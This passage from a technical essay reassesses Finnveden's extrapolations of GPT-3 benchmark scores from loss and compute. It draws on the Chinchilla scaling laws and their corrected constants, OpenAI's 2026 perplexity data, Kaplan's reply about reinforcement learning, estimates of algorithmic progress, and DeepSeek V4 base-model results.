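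Lourie and colleagues found 18 of 46 tasks predictable, or 39%, which looks much worse than Apple's results. Part of the gap comes from their definition of predictable, which required a close fit to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They sorted the other 28 tasks into those that got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend, or improved in a sudden breakthrough. A breakthrough can fit a sigmoid well, but they counted these tasks separately because sudden jumps are hard to extrapolate. So 39% is probably too low an estimate of how often a sigmoid fits. It may not be too low an estimate of how often one could have drawn the right sigmoid beforehand, which is what a forecaster needs to do.

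Some of the irregularity also depends on how the experiment is set up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one set of models and rose steadily in another, but the two research teams had used different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend among models with similar losses but a clearer one over a wider range of losses. Finnveden's eight GPT-3 models covered a wide range and were all tested in the same way, which is about as favourable as conditions get for this kind of data. PaLM came from a different laboratory, Google, and small differences in how the tests were run there could have shifted its crosses on the graphs.

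### Equal loss and equal performance

If equal loss did not mean roughly equal performance, the graph would show models with very different scores at the same horizontal position. This seems to be uncommon among models trained only to predict text. Lourie and colleagues cite three studies in which models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, tended to perform equally well when their losses were equal.

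The agreement weakens when models are trained on different text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. With loss measured on C4, both groups followed the same line on HellaSwag. With loss measured on computer code, the C4 models scored much better on HellaSwag even when their loss was worse. On CoQA, a reading test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which group seemed to be ahead. Equal loss therefore always means equal loss on a particular text. Google and OpenAI trained their models on different text, and Finnveden had no measurement of PaLM's loss on any text, so the assumption was less safe in his check than in a comparison within the GPT-3 family.

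In November 2026, OpenAI released data that avoid part of this problem. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of the company's models and proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so log-perplexity equals that loss, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, that the data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen text from OpenAI's codebase.

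Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for results such as solving a science problem or writing working code.

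Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 gives two more scores from Kaplan's reply and says the scale is Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability.

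| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o and o3 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o and o1 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than the other three | 137 |

On a graph like Finnveden's, the first three models would form a vertical column. GPT-4.5 would be further along the horizontal axis, where his curves predict higher scores, but it would be below o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could change their training in ways that worsen the measured loss without making the model weaker.

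This doesn't refute Finnveden's claim. He was forecasting the few-shot scores of larger versions of GPT-3, which learn only from predicting text, and his comparison of PaLM with GPT-3 stayed within those limits. We also can't tell from the capability scores how far above his curves o3 would be, because Anthropic's index uses a different scale from his eleven categories.

Relying on loss restricts which later models can be added to the graph. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz observed that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A forecast based on loss alone would have predicted very little improvement over those years.

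Cotra and colleagues calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after a break in the trend in February 2026. If the link between loss and performance still holds for models before reinforcement learning, those models should now be improving much faster on tests like Finnveden's. The data don't show whether they are. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, and that the sample of unseen text is small. He also noted that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubted this. Raschka wanted to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, one can't tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

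Mowshowitz also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss. Finnveden had tried to predict this for a small set of language tests, using a different loss scale. Repeating the attempt with a current model would require its few-shot scores from before reinforcement learning and its loss on the same text used to measure the older models.

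## Redoing the check on a corrected compute scale

In the 2022 check, Finnveden used the Kaplan scaling laws to estimate PaLM's loss and to convert losses into compute. He called this "pretty shaky", because DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had just argued that developers who followed those laws built models too large for their data. In May 2023 he redrew the graph using DeepMind's scaling laws and added the newer models PaLM 2 and GPT-4.

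### What the Chinchilla laws changed

According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), DeepMind's researchers trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate.

| Recommendation for ten times more compute | Model size | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's compute-only law | about 5 times | about 2 times |
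| Kaplan's two-variable law, which Finnveden used | nearly 4 times | 2 to 3 times |
| Chinchilla | about 3.2 times | about 3.2 times |

Because of these differences, Finnveden's version of the Kaplan laws implies training a trillion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, while the Chinchilla paper recommends 21.2 trillion.

The formula for loss also has a different form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

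E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which DeepMind estimated at 1.69. The second term is the loss from limited model size, and the third is the loss from limited data. These two terms make up the reducible loss. Kaplan's formula has no E, so it predicts that loss approaches zero as models and datasets grow.

### Why the same laws made one forecast sooner and another later

A commenter on *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* asked whether someone who had given even odds that a million times more compute would be enough for advanced AI should now give even odds to ten thousand times more.

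Finnveden answered that it depends on where the estimate came from. If it came from extrapolating benchmarks, as his did, the milestones should arrive sooner, because developers can reach any given loss with less compute. But Cotra's brain-based estimate starts with a fixed number of parameters and is then based on how much data a model of that size needs. That amount is larger under the Chinchilla laws, so the estimated compute goes up.

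Finnveden calculated the size of the increase using his own copy of Cotra's model. It had assumed a median of about 160 billion data points for a trillion-parameter model, with data growing roughly as the 0.8 power of model size. He changed the median to 21.2 trillion and the power to 1. The first change multiplies the data by about 130, or 2.1 orders of magnitude. The second adds another 0.4 orders of magnitude for a model 100 times larger. His median rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, the 5th percentile by about 2 and the 95th by about 3.5.

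A better training recipe should raise the estimated cost of advanced AI only if the old recipe would have left a brain-sized model short of human ability for lack of data. If the old recipe would have been good enough, developers could still use it, and they might get the same results for less by training a smaller model on more data.

### The overlaid graphs

As a shortcut for the benchmark forecast, the commenter then overlaid transparent copies of graphs from the Chinchilla paper and extended the lines by eye. Performance that took 10²⁷ FLOP under the Kaplan laws seemed to need only 10²⁵ under DeepMind's. Combined with the increase in Cotra's estimate, this would have widened the gap between the two forecasting methods by more than four orders of magnitude.

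Finnveden objected that the overlay used Kaplan's compute-only law, which he had already rejected for large models, and that the correction would therefore improve his forecast less than the overlay implied.

The two papers' losses are also not comparable. Finnveden had noticed that Chinchilla's loss can never fall below 1.69, although he had seen an estimate of about 0.7 for ideal prediction. Gwern pointed out that the lower figure was per character, while Chinchilla's was per token, and a token covers several characters. Even two losses per token are not directly comparable if the models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 500. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5.

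The commenter accepted that his method didn't work. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later calculated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that switching to the Chinchilla laws reduces the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four for the largest models of the time. That is far less than the overlay's factor of 100, although the saving grows with scale.

### PaLM's new position

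Finnveden's 2023 method avoids comparing the two papers' losses. It puts every model on the Chinchilla scale and uses only the reducible part of the loss. For PaLM, he entered the number of parameters and tokens straight into DeepMind's formula:

reducible loss = 406.4 × N^(−0.34) + 410.7 × D^(−0.28)

- With 540 billion parameters, the size term is about 0.04.
- With 780 billion tokens, the data term is about 0.19.
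- The reducible loss is therefore about 0.23, and more than four-fifths of it comes from too little data.

The model that reaches PaLM's loss with the least training compute (6 × N × D) would have about 35 billion parameters and train on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Google used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train PaLM, or 3.6 times as much.

Finnveden treated GPT-3 and its smaller versions differently because he doubted that OpenAI's training settings let the small models make full use of their data. He started from each model's measured loss, used the Kaplan laws to find the model size and amount of data needed to reach that loss, and put those numbers into the Chinchilla formula. Compared with using the actual size and data, this changed the equivalent compute by a factor of about four for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3.

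Entering GPT-3's figures directly gives a reducible loss of 0.31, which an optimal model would reach with about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. PaLM's compute on this scale is then between six and seven times GPT-3's, which is much closer to the real ratio of eight than the factor of 50 on the 2022 graph.

Finnveden fitted the new curves to PaLM as well as GPT-3, so they can't be used to test PaLM again. PaLM would probably do better against curves fitted to GPT-3's family alone than it did in 2022, because the same improvement in scores would come from a much smaller increase in compute on the corrected scale.

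### The error in DeepMind's constants

The constants in Finnveden's formula were wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the colours in a published graph and fitted the same formula to them. They got

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

DeepMind had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical dataset. The original researchers confirmed that their fitting program had also stopped too early. The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which matches the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

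Repeating the calculation for PaLM with both sets gives the following.

| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM's reducible loss | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Share of it from limited data | 82% | 70% |
| Cheapest model with the same loss | 35 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens | 116 billion parameters, 2.1 trillion tokens |
| Compute for that model | 7 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
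| PaLM's lead over GPT-3 in equivalent compute | 6.6 times | 7.6 times |

On the corrected scale, PaLM looks less wasteful, since Google used only 1.7 times the necessary compute. The assessment of its scores should hardly change, because its distance from GPT-3 is nearly the same. But PaLM's position on the axis now corresponds to twice as much compute as before, so the compute estimate for any milestone a little beyond it also increases by about a factor of two.

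The formula may also need revision. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a variant that, on one large set of training runs, had about a third of Chinchilla's error when extrapolated to larger models and less than half when extrapolated to more data. On the most distant runs, which more closely resemble forecasting several orders of magnitude ahead, the two were almost equally accurate, with errors of 2.3 and 2.5.

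### PaLM 2 and GPT-4

Google didn't publish the size of PaLM 2, so Finnveden relied on a leak reported by CNBC that gave 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. That works out to 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times PaLM's compute. Google also reported only one-shot scores for PaLM 2, so he redrew the graph with one-shot results for all three models.

Finnveden's comments on PaLM applied about equally well to PaLM 2. SuperGLUE was again above the curve, while completion, Winograd and question answering were below it. The average was slightly above trend if PaLM 2 was equivalent to an optimal model trained with 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and slightly below if the figure was 1.4 × 10²⁵. He considered both figures plausible.

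The repeated pattern of misses suggests that several curves had the wrong slope or ceiling, and that the errors happened to cancel in the average. If PaLM's misses had been noise, PaLM 2 should have missed in different places. Finnveden suggested that GPT-3's many points still dominated the curves and that PaLM 2 was similar to PaLM. Both models also came from Google, so anything unusual in how Google ran the tests could have affected both.

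For GPT-4, Finnveden used an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the research group Epoch and assumed that OpenAI had trained it optimally. OpenAI had published scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4 against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder set | School science questions | Above |
| HellaSwag | How an everyday situation continues | As expected |
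| WinoGrande | Which person or thing a pronoun refers to | Below |
| DROP | Reading a paragraph and doing arithmetic with it | Below |

The average was again on trend. Finnveden had expected improved methods and fine-tuning to make GPT-4 do better than its compute suggested, so he judged it perhaps slightly below trend. Four nearly saturated benchmarks, one per curve, can't support a much stronger conclusion.

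### Allowing for better methods

Finnveden had made the same allowance for the two years between GPT-3 and PaLM. He thought this allowance put PaLM below trend, but he didn't say by how much.

Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 measurements of how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard texts. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over two years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 7, with a range from 3 to 40.

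On the 2022 graph, a factor of seven is half the distance between GPT-3 and PaLM. Suppose a category's sigmoid rises from 0.60 at GPT-3 to 0.75 at PaLM. Half that distance further along, it reaches 0.81, so a PaLM score of 0.75 that had matched the forecast exactly would be six points below it.

But that graph also exaggerated PaLM's lead in compute by a factor of six, because GPT-3's measured loss was worse than the formula predicted. If PaLM's loss was worse than predicted to a similar degree, the two adjustments nearly cancel and PaLM is back on trend. If GPT-3 fell short only because smaller models need several passes over their data, as Finnveden believed, PaLM's shortfall should be much smaller, and his conclusion that PaLM was below trend still holds.

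I would also expect PaLM to have gained less than the average rate implies.

The 2025 study *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older architecture to the transformer, and most of the rest to the change from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's. GPT-3 was already a transformer, and Google didn't follow the Chinchilla recipe for PaLM, so a factor of seven is probably too generous.

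A newer estimate is higher and even less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a single capability scale. The researchers used three families of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how much capability rises with compute, and attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to better methods. They estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, but results from the three families ranged from no reduction to a factor of 50.

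Either rate suggests that Finnveden was too cautious about progress in methods in 2020, when he wrote that a 10- to 100-fold gain within five years wouldn't surprise him. Halving every 8.4 months gives a gain of about 140-fold in five years, and sixfold a year gives nearly 8,000-fold.

### Scoring the long-range forecast

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden forecast how much compute models would need for close-to-maximum scores. The table compares later models with his central forecast, shown both for naive scaling and with his discounts for better software and possible bottlenecks.

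| Model or forecast | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 times |
| PaLM 2, from the leaked figures | about 23 times |
| GPT-4, from Epoch's estimate | about 65 times |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under about 320 times |
| Least that naive scaling would need | about 1,000 times |
| Central forecast with his discounts | 10,000 to 100,000 times |
| Central forecast for naive scaling | 100,000 to 1 million times |

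The figure for Claude comes from Kaplan, who wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's models with under 10²⁶ FLOP. That limit is about 2.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. According to the LessWrong user backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Anthropic clarified that it includes training after pretraining. A reply pointed out that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

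Nobody has tested the naive forecast directly. It concerns 2020 methods, and a developer with a thousand times GPT-3's compute has no reason to use them. The discounted version allows for better methods, so a recent model's scores from before reinforcement learning can offer some evidence about it, if the developer reports them.

The Chinese company DeepSeek does this for V4-Pro-Base, whose weights anyone can download. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, so every trillion tokens of training takes about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly as much as all of GPT-3's training. DeepSeek would have needed over 100 trillion tokens to reach 100 times GPT-3's compute. The TriviaQA score below is from the same report, and the other two are from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

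| Benchmark | GPT-3, few-shot | V4-Pro-Base | Examples in V4's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71.2 | 85.6 | 5 |
| HellaSwag | 79.3 | 88.0 | 0 |
| DROP | 36.5 | 88.7 | 1 |

With 100% as the maximum on all three, the normalised average rises from 0.60 to 0.86. That is a large improvement, mostly from DROP, but it isn't clearly "close to optimal". The comparison is also imperfect because the prompts differ and DeepSeek's training data may contain some of the questions, which have been online for years.

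A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on the ceiling. Suppose 0.95 is close to optimal and naive scaling reaches it at 5.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's compute, the middle of Finnveden's range. A sigmoid through GPT-3's average then reaches V4's average at about 1,200 times GPT-3's compute. If DeepSeek used 10 to 100 times GPT-3's compute, better methods must account for the remaining factor of 12 to 120. Six years of progress at the rate in the 2024 estimate would supply a factor of nearly 400, so V4 would be below the forecast.

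But Ho and colleagues note that some benchmarks contain many errors, which limits the possible score. If the real maximum average on these three is 0.92, the same sigmoid reaches V4's result at about 75,000 times GPT-3's compute. Better methods must then have supplied a factor of 750 to 7,500, and V4 would be above the forecast at the 2024 rate but below it in both cases at sixfold a year.

Finnveden's own revision implies an earlier date than his 2020 forecast. In May 2023 he read the refitted curves as showing that reaching 90% would take about one more order of magnitude of compute, and 95% about three. Counting from PaLM or GPT-4, that puts 95% at four to five orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, about the same as his discounted forecast. Few-shot results on all the old benchmarks from a base model trained with more than 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would help show whether even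 that estimate is too high.
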